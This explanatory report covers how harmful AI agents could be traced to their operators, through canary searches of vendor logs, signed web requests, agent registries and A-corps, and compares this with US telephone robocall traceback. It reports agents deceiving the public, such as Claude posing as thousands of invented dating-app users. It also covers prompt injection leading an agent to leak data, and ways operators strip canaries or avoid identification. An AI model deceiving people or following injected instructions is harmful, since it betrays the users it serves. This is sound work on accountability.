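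The trail can also lead to another victim, because some relays use keys stolen from real companies. In one case in the September report, data thieves used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the relay secretly substituted a cheap model on its own machine, the vendor the lamp fraudster thought he was using would have no trace of him.

The text of a request sometimes identifies a customer when the account details do not. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The application described the laboratory where the work would take place, since grant applications have to identify the applicant. The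 text of a false refund claim is less useful for tracing because it is written to hide who is making the claim.

Relays have also carried agents that deceived the public. Anthropic linked a network of more than 20 dating apps to a studio in China. On these apps, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio bought much of its access to Claude through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts, including some that the studio's employees held directly. The studio's app store listings, web domains and staff made it more visible than a lone fraudster. Many of the cases in Anthropic's report relied on resellers or relays in China, but Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they don't indicate what share of harmful agents use a relay.

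Blocking a pooled account cuts off every customer on it, and most of them may be students and programmers. They can't easily complain to a vendor whose terms they were breaking. The fraudster loses a few hours at most, because the relay can send his next request through another account. To stop him, the vendor would have to ban every account in the pool or persuade the relay to drop him.

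## Can an agent's action be linked to an account by technical means?

The lamp shop has the 600 claims and the model vendor has the requests that produced them, but there is normally nothing in either set of records to link it to the other. Researchers have proposed two ways to connect an agent's act to an account. An investigator can plant recognisable content where the agent will read it, then have the vendor search its logs for that content. This can expose an operator who doesn't cooperate, but only one who uses a vendor's model. Alternatively, agents can carry identification, so that the shop receives something traceable with each claim. This works wherever the model runs, as long as the operator attaches the identification.

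### Planting content for the agent to read

An agent's program usually copies what it reads into its next model request, which is how the shop's question about the broken lamp got into the vendor's log. Chocron and colleagues use this to trace agents. They call the planted content a canary, and their protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party acting for the victim, such as the police, works out what the agent reads and places canaries there.
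2. The investigator notes when the agent read them, then sends each participating vendor a description of the canaries and a narrow window of time to search.
3. Each vendor searches every session that was active in that window, a session being one continuous piece of work such as a conversation. The search runs on the vendor's own systems, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' text.
4. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions, each tied to an account. The vendor can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the investigator for legal process.

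Planting is easiest when the agent answers messages or calls, because the investigator can contact it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the investigator has to predict where it will go next. The lamp fraudster's agent chooses its target but is easy to predict, since it returns to the same form hundreds of times.

Chocron and colleagues argue that the courts can't link an agent's action to an account on their own. Before investigators can compel a vendor to hand over records, they have to know which vendor holds them and roughly which session they need. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, don't help much because at best they show which model wrote a text, and millions of accounts may use that model.

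The simplest kind of canary is lexical, meaning an exact string of characters that is unique within the search window, such as a random code, a file name or a case number. Any unique, long enough string that the agent read will work, even if nobody planted it deliberately. If the lamp shop's site displayed a new claim number after each claim, and the program passed that page to the model, the vendor could use those 600 numbers as canaries and search for them the next morning.

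A fraudster who knows about canaries can have his program alter the text before it reaches the model. The program could replace each claim number with a placeholder and restore the real number afterwards, without hindering the fraud. Legitimate software can also destroy a lexical canary, for instance when speech recognition mistranscribes a code or a program summarises a long page.

A semantic canary is content that the vendor recognises by its meaning, style or structure rather than its exact wording. For example, the shop's support staff might write impatiently or keep returning to the subject of delivery. The vendor searches its sessions with a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties. Many people write impatiently, so no single property identifies a session. The investigator therefore secretly picks *k* properties at random from a list of *n* and includes them all in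 what the agent reads. A session matches if the vendor detects at least *m* of the *k*.

Suppose the list has 30 properties, the investigator draws five, and three are enough for a match. The operator may know the list but not which five the investigator drew, and he has to remove at least three of those five to avoid a match. If his program strips ten of the 30 properties from everything it reads, he has a 19 per cent chance of removing enough. Stripping 20 raises his chance to 81 per cent, and he must strip 28 to be certain.

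The investigator picks properties that carry information the agent needs, so stripping them should hurt the operator. The properties are also about equally common and look ordinary in context, so that none stands out. The operator could instead drop every conversation that contains three or more of the 30, but many innocent conversations would too, so a scammer would lose victims. Chocron and colleagues don't claim to prove that dropping conversations always hurts the operator, because the harm depends on how often the properties occur together.

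The defence works better against agents that have to read a lot of text. A romance scammer's agent has to follow weeks of conversation, which leaves plenty of room for canaries that it can't discard without undermining the scam. The refund agent reads only a short form and makes up the rest, so there is little room for canaries.

### How well canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and the hacking exercises. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, lexical canaries in conversations identified nearly every session, with almost no false matches, as long as the text reached the model unchanged. When another model paraphrased the text first, only about a fifth of them survived. The same version gives these results for semantic canaries:

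| Setting | Canaries planted | Needed for a match | Sessions found, text unaltered | Sessions found, text paraphrased | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises (45 runs per condition) | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Near zero |

A later revision uses larger comparison sets of about 180,000 unmarked conversations, 200,000 unmarked web pages and 300 unmarked hacking sessions. It also plants three, five or nine canaries in each conversation instead of 20. Both versions used conversations written by a language model, so neither shows how well the method would work on real customers' traffic.

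Even a low rate of false matches can be a problem when a vendor has many active sessions. If 50,000 were active in the search window, a 1 per cent rate would flag 500 innocent ones. Finding no false matches in 7,000 pages is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 2,300, which would flag some 20 innocent sessions in 50,000. The investigator can plant a new set of canaries on another day and look for accounts that match both times. In the chat example, this would cut 500 false matches to about five if the errors were independent. They may not be, because a customer whose work resembles the first set will probably match the second too. A semantic match therefore justifies a closer look at an account, but it is poor grounds for naming somebody. A match on a long random code is much stronger evidence.

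The hacking exercises also tested whether removing canaries impairs the agent. In the first version, the agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts with unfiltered input, but in only four of 45 when a filter tried to remove the lexical canaries. This supports the argument that evading canaries makes an agent less effective, but the filter wasn't a strong one, since it was a second copy of the small model that ran the agent. In the revision, a filter instructed to look for canaries let through 62 per cent of those in the pages' metadata, while a filter without such instructions let through only 24 per cent. A better filter might remove more canaries and impair the agent less.

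Canaries survived filtering most often where the agent had to read them. The informed filter let through 77 per cent of those in file names and 70 per cent of those in visible codes, but only half of those in hidden form fields.

Searching for lexical canaries appears to take little compute. In a test on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the numerical codes in which vendors already store text was about twice as fast as searching the characters. The compute needed depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. Semantic canaries take more compute because the vendor has to run a classifier on each of those sessions, though vendors already run similar classifiers for safety monitoring.

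### What the vendor has to keep

None of this works if the vendor has deleted the text. OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, which would give the lamp shop ample time, since it noticed the fraud by morning. But OpenAI reported the Medicare breach after 84 days. If a customer's agent had broken in, the vendor might have deleted the text weeks before anybody looked.

An operator could also avoid canary searches by choosing a service that keeps no text, such as Claude Opus 4.8 on AWS. A thief might avoid them by stealing the key of a customer whose content OpenAI leaves out of its abuse logs. Semantic searches may have an even shorter deadline, because Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors hold what the classifier needs in a short-lived cache. The investigator would have to ask soon after planting the canaries.

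Resellers also complicate the search. Chocron and colleagues count OpenRouter as a vendor, but it would normally have no text to search. The vendor supplying the model might have the text, but searching it would identify only OpenRouter's account, and OpenRouter would still have to work out which of its customers sent the request.

The protocol also assumes that vendors search honestly and that operators can't tamper with the vendors' logs. An operator can avoid the search by choosing a vendor that doesn't take part. An honest search is harder to assume when the vendor is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had been able to send distinctive strings from its own systems to every large vendor, OpenAI might have found them in its agents' transcripts before the two companies made the connection on 20 July. But OpenAI would have had to search its internal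 tests as well as its customers' sessions, and then report itself.

### Signed web requests

If agents carried identification, tracing them would not require searching anyone's text. Automated visitors to a website already send a name with each request, but any program can send any name. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon complains that Perplexity's Comet agent presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

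Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the company running the agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key at a fixed location on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes a pointer to the public key, which the site uses to check the signature. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, so a scraper can no longer pass itself off as OpenAI's. US telephone companies sign calls on a similar principle.

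No central authority has to issue the key, and the signature identifies only the domain the agent belongs to. As Srinivasan notes, this identifies the company operating the bot, not its user. If the lamp fraudster used a large company's hosted agent, the shop could report the signature and the time to that company, which could look up his account. If he wrote his own program, he could leave the requests unsigned or sign them with a key on a newly bought domain.

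Refusing unsigned requests would not stop him either. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents sign their traffic while others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, where a site may be unable to tell them from the customer. Turning away unsigned agents therefore encourages fraudsters to make their agents look human.

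Requiring signatures would also turn away many honest agents. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard had adopted signatures for agent traffic by January 2026, according to Srinivasan. Meta began signing its agent's requests around 12 October, without an announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few of those requests carried a signature by the end of that month.

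If all of a company's customers share one signature, a site that blocks one of them blocks them all. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how intermediaries hide the users behind agents from the servers that receive the traffic. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This ID can distinguish customers without naming them, like the hashed codes that resellers send to model vendors.

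Payment systems offer a different kind of identifier. Under x402, a protocol built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent pays for access from a digital wallet and signs the payment with the wallet's key. Srinivasan argues that this shows which user authorised the agent, and so provides the chain of authorisation that Web Bot Auth lacks. But a wallet is a pseudonym that anyone can create, and it leads to a person only if a company such as a cryptocurrency exchange has checked who owns it.

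### Identifying the operator

Three other proposals try to connect the agent to a legally responsible person. Chan and colleagues combine identity binding, which links a verified person or firm to an agent, with an agent ID. The ID belongs to one instance of an agent, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own tools, memory and history. Unlike an ordinary login token, which works at only one service, an agent ID could connect harms suffered by several victims. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help when an agent splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

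Chan and colleagues leave open who would issue the IDs. An intermediary that held the user's identity could release it, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. The scheme's reliability would depend on how well the information behind the IDs was checked. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

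Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design that came out of an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An operator registers with a third-party registry and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" for the agent. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the owner through the registry.

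The site decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as the model it uses, the person it acts for and what that person has authorised. Riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, would require more information. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and disclose them only through legal process after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues say industry could begin with existing standards and would need no new law.

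Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the owner's name on the public record. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties every action of an AI system to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another. Thin identity is what matters for finding the operator. They propose a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI agents would run and humans would own. The law would require the owners to identify themselves, and a national registry would list them along with the company's public keys.

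An A-corp's agents would sign everything they did. The agent in charge would hold a master key and could issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. An investigator could trace a harmful act from its signature to the token, then to the master key, and then to the owners. The law would treat any act signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own, so nobody would have to decide whether 17 copies of a model were one agent or 17. This would simplify tracing, but someone who stole a token could commit fraud in the A-corp's name.

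| Scheme | Who issues the identifier | What the recipient learns | Who can unmask the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The company running the agent creates its own key | The domain that the agent belongs to | That company, if it knows its customer |
| Agent ID with identity binding | Undecided | The ID and any certificates attached to it | An intermediary, for authorised parties |
| Pseudonymous registry | A third-party registry | That a responsible person is registered, plus any profile details it may see | The registry or escrow holder, after legal process |
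| A-corp | A national public registry | The company and its human owners | Anyone who looks up the record |

### Four kinds of operator

How well these methods work depends on who the operator is and where the model runs. The self-hosted case in the table below covers only operators who are willing to carry identification.

| Method | Careless operator | Malicious operator | Customer behind a relay | Self-hosted model |
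|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical canary | Finds the account | Fails if the program rewrites text | Finds the relay's accounts | Fails |
| Semantic canary | Finds the account, perhaps among false matches | Found most accounts in tests against weak filters | Finds the relay's accounts | Fails |
| Web Bot Auth | Finds the company running the agent, if it signs | Fails if he leaves requests unsigned or uses a throwaway domain | Relay makes no difference | Works |
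| Agent ID with identity binding | Finds the operator | Fails if he omits the ID or steals one | Relay makes no difference | Works |
| Pseudonymous registry | Finds the operator, after legal process | Fails if he doesn't register or uses a false identity | Relay makes no difference | Works |
| A-corp | Finds the owner in a public record | Fails if he stays outside the system or hires a front man | Relay makes no difference | Works |

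Careless but honest operators are the easiest to trace because they have no reason to remove canaries or hide their signatures. Canaries would also make it possible to trace operators who never thought of registering. But the account may not belong to the person most at fault. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The trace would lead to the agent's owner, who is also a victim of the attack.

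A malicious operator will avoid any form of identification he can. The lamp fraudster will carry an ID only if the shop refuses to deal with him otherwise, and because the shop can't reliably tell his agent from a human customer, it would have to demand identification from everyone. Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption of A-corps won't be enough and the law will need to require them. But a requirement that applies only to agents is hard to enforce at a shop that can't recognise one. Under the tiered approach of Hadfield and colleagues, a $40 refund might not require any identification, just as people don't show a passport to pay cash.

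Mandatory identification looks more practical for services that already check their customers' identities, such as banks. For other services, limiting what an agent can do may help more. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a new confirmation from the customer before any unusual action, and a way to undo what the agent did. The lamp shop could send store credit only to the email address on the original order. That would have stopped most of the fraud without identifying anybody, though the shop would still have nobody to pursue for its past losses.

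A relay only partly blocks canary searches. The vendor would find the relay's accounts, but the relay may refuse to say whose requests they carried. Still, if the fraudster's 600 claims had passed through 300 pooled accounts, a search for the shop's 600 claim numbers could reveal all 300, and the vendor could then ban much of the pool at once. Nothing else in the vendor's logs connects those accounts so directly. The fraudster would remain anonymous, however, and the relay could buy more accounts.

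A relay doesn't affect the identification that an agent shows to the shop, because the relay handles only the model path. Self-hosting the model doesn't affect it either, so a consumer firm that runs its own model could still sign its agent's requests and register the agent. However, people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), so nobody can build the identification permanently into the model. None of these methods works against a malicious operator with a self-hosted model unless the recipient insists on identification.

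### Privacy and escrow

A registry of agents would also be a record of the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make others reluctant to express new ideas. If an ID's history leaked, attackers could use it to pick out valuable targets and learn which services those targets' agents visit. Hadfield and colleagues accept that an agent's ID could accumulate a record of a person's dealings, as a passport records their travels.

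They propose letting a shop recognise an agent by a pseudonym, while the owner's name stays in escrow until a court or similar authority orders its release. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each recipient gets a different pseudonym for the same person, so two shops can't combine their records to profile a customer.

This protects well against prying shops and advertisers, but less well against the risks of the registry itself, which would still hold a list that criminals might steal or officials might demand. If sites contacted the registry every time they checked an agent, it would also learn which sites each agent visited. A credential that sites could verify without contacting the registry would avoid that. The protection would also depend heavily on whether opening the escrow required a judge's order or just a letter from any official, and Hadfield and colleagues don't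 specify the legal threshold.

Strong protection makes it harder for victims to seek redress. If the lamp fraudster sent one claim to each of 600 shops, each would see a different pseudonym, and none could afford a court case over $40. Only the registry could see that one operator was behind all the claims. It could count complaints against an operator without naming him and suspend his registration once they reached a set number, but that would give a private registry a policing role.

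Canary searches don't require anyone to register, which Chocron and colleagues present as an advantage. But they carry their own privacy risk. A government could plant a distinctive phrase on a dissident's website and ask vendors which users' agents had read it. Vendors would need to require legal process before answering, for the same reasons that apply to opening an escrow.

Some engineers would rather design systems that make tracing impossible. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets sites separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how many requests they make, without connecting any request to a particular sender. Such a limit might have stopped the lamp fraudster after his third claim, but the system would also have prevented anyone from finding out who made the first three.

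### What standards bodies have adopted

By late 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had approved a general method for signing web messages but no standard for identifying an agent's operator. Its working group on the subject, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is active and has an approved charter. The detailed protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), dates from June, but TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, says it was still a proposal from individuals that the group had not adopted. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta have started signing messages before the rules are final.

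In April, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) set out possible uses to help the group decide on its scope. Rijo reports that a new coalition also plans to take agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

At least three sessions at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco dealt with identifying agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions in the groups responsible for delegated logins and for the identity of software that runs across several systems, and in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do on other people's behalf. Flanagan, who works on digital identity, found most of the problems familiar from decades of earlier standards work, but was still asking why anyone wants to identify agents. The answer affects the design, because a site that only wants to keep out impostors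 needs a company's signature, whereas a shop trying to recover money needs a person's name.

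## How does telephone traceback work?

The victim of a scam call sees a number that the caller may have faked, and the call may have passed through half a dozen companies, none of which knows the whole route. Investigators in the United States can still trace the call to a customer's name within days, without a subpoena. Each company on the route has to tell them who handed it the call, so the call itself doesn't need to identify the caller.

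### One call, four companies

Suppose a woman in Ohio answers her mobile phone at 10.14 on a Tuesday morning. A recording says that her bank has blocked a $900 payment and tells her to press 1 for the fraud department. Her screen shows the bank's real number.

The fraudster has an account with Quickdial, a small company that sells calls over the internet. Quickdial has no connection to the woman's mobile carrier, Northline, so it pays a wholesaler, Harbour, to take its calls. Harbour passes this call to a larger wholesaler, Midway, which passes it to Northline. Wholesalers often choose the cheapest route for each call, so the fraudster's next call to Ohio may go through different companies. All four companies named here are invented.

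An investigator starts with the woman's number, the number on her screen and the exact time of the call, and works upstream.

| Company asked | What it finds in its records | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| Northline | A call to the woman at 10.14 that arrived from Midway | Midway |
| Midway | The same call, arriving from Harbour | Harbour |
| Harbour | The same call, arriving from Quickdial | Quickdial |
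| Quickdial | The same call, placed from a customer's account | The customer |

Northline, Midway and Harbour each look up one call in records they already keep because carriers charge each other for the calls they hand over. They don't need to know anything about the fraudster, and the false number on the screen doesn't matter. Lying is risky because a company that names the wrong source sends the investigator to somebody who has no record of the call.

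Each company has 24 hours to answer a request from a regulator, the police or the industry's tracing body (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Weekends and public holidays don't count. The limit applies to each company separately, so the Ohio trace could take four working days even if all four companies obeyed the rule.

Traceback doesn't require a judge's approval. US law generally forbids telephone companies from disclosing their customers' call records, but allows it to protect people from fraudulent or unlawful use of the network. The lamp shop, by contrast, would need a separate subpoena for each company in its chain. Investigators can learn the identity of Quickdial's customer through traceback, but they still need legal process to get more from Quickdial, such as bank details.

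Investigators can trace a scam campaign without a complaint from someone it called. A campaign may play the same recording to a million people, and tracing a handful of those calls can be enough to find its source. Investigators collect examples from unused numbers set up to attract scam calls, services that screen voicemail, and the banks and shops that scammers impersonate.

The trace can still fail. Harbour might ignore the request, and investigators would then not know where Harbour got the call. If the call came from abroad, the first American company to handle it, known as the gateway provider, would name a foreign company that American officials can't easily compel to answer. Quickdial can also only pass on the name its customer gave, which may be false.

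If Quickdial's customer is another reseller, the trace continues. In a February 2026 enforcement advisory, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reminded companies that resell mobile service on another company's network that they too count as providers and have to answer traceback requests.

### Who runs it

American carriers were already tracing some calls voluntarily when Congress passed the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act at the end of 2019. The act targets robocalls, which are automatically dialled or recorded calls. It required the FCC, which regulates the country's telephone service, to register a single private consortium to lead the tracing. It also allowed the FCC to publish the names of companies that refuse to take part.

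In 2020 the FCC chose the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, to trace calls. The group's staff pick the calls to trace and enter the details in an online portal. The portal notifies the first company, and once that company has named the company it received the call from, the portal notifies that one. The group gives its results to the FCC and other authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, who can sue callers and carriers.

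The Industry Traceback Group can't punish anyone. FCC rules require companies to answer the group's requests, and the FCC steps in when they don't. A routine trace therefore needs no government official, which makes it easy to run many.

### What makes a carrier answer

A small internet calling company may have little more than a website and some rented servers, and its owner may be abroad, so a fine may not deter it. Losing its connection to the American telephone network is a stronger threat, because the company would then have nothing to sell.

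The FCC controls that connection through the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list of telephone companies that opened in April 2021. The list grew out of another part of the TRACED Act, which required carriers to sign their calls cryptographically. Carriers given extra time to comply had to fight robocalls by other means, and the FCC wanted all of them to state publicly how they were doing so. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the list now covers every kind of provider, including resellers without their own equipment, and holds over 11,000 filings. Each filing identifies the business and describes its plan for keeping illegal calls off its network.

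A company may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider is on the list. If the FCC removes Quickdial, Harbour has to refuse Quickdial's calls or break the rules itself. For this to work, Harbour and every other company that Quickdial might approach must comply, but the FCC doesn't need to find Quickdial's owner or win a case against him in a foreign court.

tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes an order that the FCC's Enforcement Bureau issued in March against a provider called Belthrough. The order gave the companies immediately downstream of Belthrough 30 days to block its traffic. It also removed Belthrough from the database, which gave all providers two business days to stop taking calls directly from it. Belthrough had certified, under penalty of perjury, that it would help the FCC investigate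 illegal robocalls, and the bureau removed it for failing to do so.

Removing a provider takes much longer than the one day a carrier has to answer a traceback request. The FCC first notified SK Teleco, a provider it linked to calls that impersonated Walmart, in December 2025. According to Cord Cutters News' *The FCC Stops a Robocaller Who Pretended to Be Walmart*, SK Teleco had answered none of the Industry Traceback Group's requests about those calls. It replied inadequately to the notice and didn't reply to the FCC's April order to explain itself. The FCC then removed it, at least four months after the first notice, and told other companies to block its traffic. SK Teleco can return only if two FCC bureaus agree.

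The FCC can act against several such companies at once. On 27 August 2026, it ordered a group of companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the list, because each had ignored multiple traceback requests. On 13 November it removed eight providers for the same reason, bringing the total removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400, as Keith reports.

That total is a poor measure of traceback, however. The FCC removed over 1,200 of those companies on a single day, after a review of defective filings (*FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025). It removed only about 200 at other times, and not all of those removals concerned tracebacks.

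The FCC can also punish a company for accepting calls from a provider that was never on the list. It has proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam, a gateway provider, for taking calls from Axfone, a foreign company. Some of the calls impersonated banks. Mondaq's *FCC proposes $4.5 million fine against gateway provider* reports that Axfone had been Voxbeam's customer since 2012, but that the account involved had placed no calls between November 2018 and the end of March 2025. The FCC began enforcing the ban on unlisted foreign providers in April 2023, while the account was dormant. A carrier that checked the list only when it took on new customers would have missed Axfone.

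To prove the alleged offence in the Voxbeam case, the FCC only has to show that Axfone wasn't on the list, that its calls displayed American numbers and that Voxbeam accepted them. It doesn't have to show that Voxbeam knew about the bank scam or should have spotted it.

### Signed calls

People answering the phone rely on the displayed number, although traceback doesn't. For decades, a caller with the right equipment could display any number. The TRACED Act required the FCC to make carriers adopt a remedy called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. The deadline was June 2021, with extensions for some carriers.

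Under STIR/SHAKEN, the company that puts a call on the network attaches a short signed statement containing the number calling, the number called, the time, a tracking code and a letter grade. The company signs it much as agents sign web requests under Web Bot Auth, and the carrier at the other end can tell from the signature which company signed. A telephone company can sign calls only after the scheme's administrators accept it as a provider, whereas anybody with a web domain can publish a key for Web Bot Auth.

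The letter tells the receiving carrier how much the signing company claims to know.

| Level | Does the signer know the customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No; it knows only where the call entered its network | No |

In the Ohio case, Quickdial knows its customer but has no reason to believe that he is allowed to use the bank's number, so it can honestly give the call a B at most. If he rented his own number from Quickdial, his calls would deserve an A even if they were scams, because the grade doesn't depend on what the caller says.

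A signature can also shorten a trace. If Quickdial's signature reaches Northline intact, the Industry Traceback Group can see who signed the call and go straight to Quickdial. But the signature travels only over internet-based connections, so if Harbour hands the call to Midway through older equipment, the signature is lost and the group has to trace the call one company at a time. Some carriers also don't sign properly. In May 2026 the FCC complained that not all providers were meeting their obligations, and proposed stricter standards for choosing a grade.

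### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

The state's attorney general received complaints and opened an investigation the next day. The Industry Traceback Group followed the calls upstream to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them on the network, and Lingo named its customer, a Texas firm called Life Corporation. Lingo suspended Life's service after learning of the investigation. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the attorney general named both companies and ordered Life to stop breaking the state's election law. The same day, the FCC demanded that Lingo stop carrying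 illegal traffic.

Life's business was placing calls for other people, so investigators still had to find out who had hired it. The public learned who it was later that month, when a magician from New Orleans told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer then admitted that he was behind the calls. The traceback had led to a company that held the client's details, but not to the client.

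Lingo had given nearly 4,000 of the calls an A, in effect assuring other carriers that Life was entitled to use a number that belonged to somebody else. It had taken Life's word for this without checking the number. A better identity check would not have helped, because Lingo already knew who its customer was.

The FCC used different rules against the caller and the carrier. In May 2024 it proposed to fine Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It also proposed to fine Lingo $2 million for signing the calls wrongly. In August, Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers, their numbers and its upstream providers more carefully. The FCC finalized Kramer's full fine in September.

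Neither penalty was for cloning Biden's voice. Kramer would have faced the same caller ID charge if he had hired a person to imitate Biden. In February 2024, after the calls, the FCC confirmed that its limits on artificial and prerecorded voices cover AI-generated voices.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. He said afterwards that he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine. The FCC can't collect such a fine itself, so it has to ask the Justice Department to sue. Lingo, a company that needs the FCC's goodwill to stay in business, agreed to pay less than three months after the FCC proposed a fine. Fines go to the government, so the League of Women Voters and some of the people who received the calls had to bring their own lawsuit.

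### The rules in force and the 2026 proposals

Existing FCC rules impose two broad duties on phone companies. The know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires the company that puts a call on the network to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop its customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule requires every provider to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls aren't sending it a high volume of illegal traffic.

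Neither rule specifies which documents to ask for or what counts as a reasonable step. In the Ohio case, Quickdial has to know the fraudster, and Harbour has to know Quickdial but not the fraudster. Midway has to vet Harbour but not Quickdial.

In 2026 the FCC proposed to make both duties more specific, along with its rules on telephone numbers and on the database.

| Subject | Rule in force | Proposal |
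|---|---|---|
| Customers (April) | Take "affirmative, effective measures", including knowing the customer | Collect and verify set items of information; minimum fine of $2,500 per call |
| Upstream providers (May) | Take "reasonable and effective steps" against high volumes of illegal traffic | Collect and verify information about each provider, monitor its traffic and cut off bad ones |
| Telephone numbers (March) | Some internet calling companies that get numbers directly must certify and disclose certain facts | Extend this to all companies that get numbers directly and to resellers; ban resale beyond one level |
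| Database (July) | File an entry; take calls only from listed providers | Demand more information, carry out audits and make it harder for removed companies to return |

The proposal on checking customers would apply only to the company that puts the call on the network. On 30 April the FCC suggested that these companies might have to verify a customer's name, address, government identification and an alternative phone number before starting service. It is also considering how long they should keep the records and when they should recheck a customer, for instance after a sudden change in traffic.

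The law firm Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* describes the proposed minimum fine of $2,500 per call. A carrier whose poor checks let through 4,000 illegal calls, roughly the number Lingo gave an A, would face at least $10 million, ten times what Lingo paid. Quickdial might earn only a few cents from each call, so one bad customer could cost it far more than many good ones bring in.

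Under the May proposal, Harbour would have to confirm that Quickdial was on the list, read its plan for stopping illegal calls, and look for it on certain national security and enforcement lists. If Quickdial claimed to sign its calls, Harbour would also have to confirm that it had obtained the token needed to sign them. Harbour would then have to monitor Quickdial's traffic and refuse its business if the evidence showed that Quickdial was, or was likely to be, a source of illegal calls. Mintz describes the two proposals as an attempt to "deputize" telephone companies.

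The FCC would also make a company's right to sign a call with an A or a B depend partly on how well it had checked the customer or provider the call came from. At present, a carrier can pass on a customer's unverified claim as its own assurance, as Lingo did.

The March proposal concerns the numbers that callers display. A scammer who rents a real number doesn't have to fake one, and can replace it when call-screening services start marking it as a likely scam. Carriers get numbers from a national administrator, but the numbers may then pass through several resellers. The FCC says that some of the most extensive illegal robocalling schemes involve resellers, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that most of its robocall investigations involved resold numbers. Under the proposal, Quickdial could buy numbers from a carrier and assign them to its own customers, but couldn't sell them to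 another reseller. An investigator tracing a number would then have to get past at most one reseller.

False documents are a problem for all of these checks. Mintz describes a case in which the FCC alleges that a company called Mexico IP Phone tried to get numbers directly by submitting a forged FCC document. The FCC could easily recognise that forgery, but a small carrier would find it much harder to tell whether a scan of a foreign passport is genuine.

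The July proposal responds to the FCC's concern that bad companies can get into the database, and that those it removes can get back in. Quickdial's owner, for example, might register a new company under another name. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that the attorneys general of nearly every state have also suggested ways to strengthen the database, and that Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls a month.

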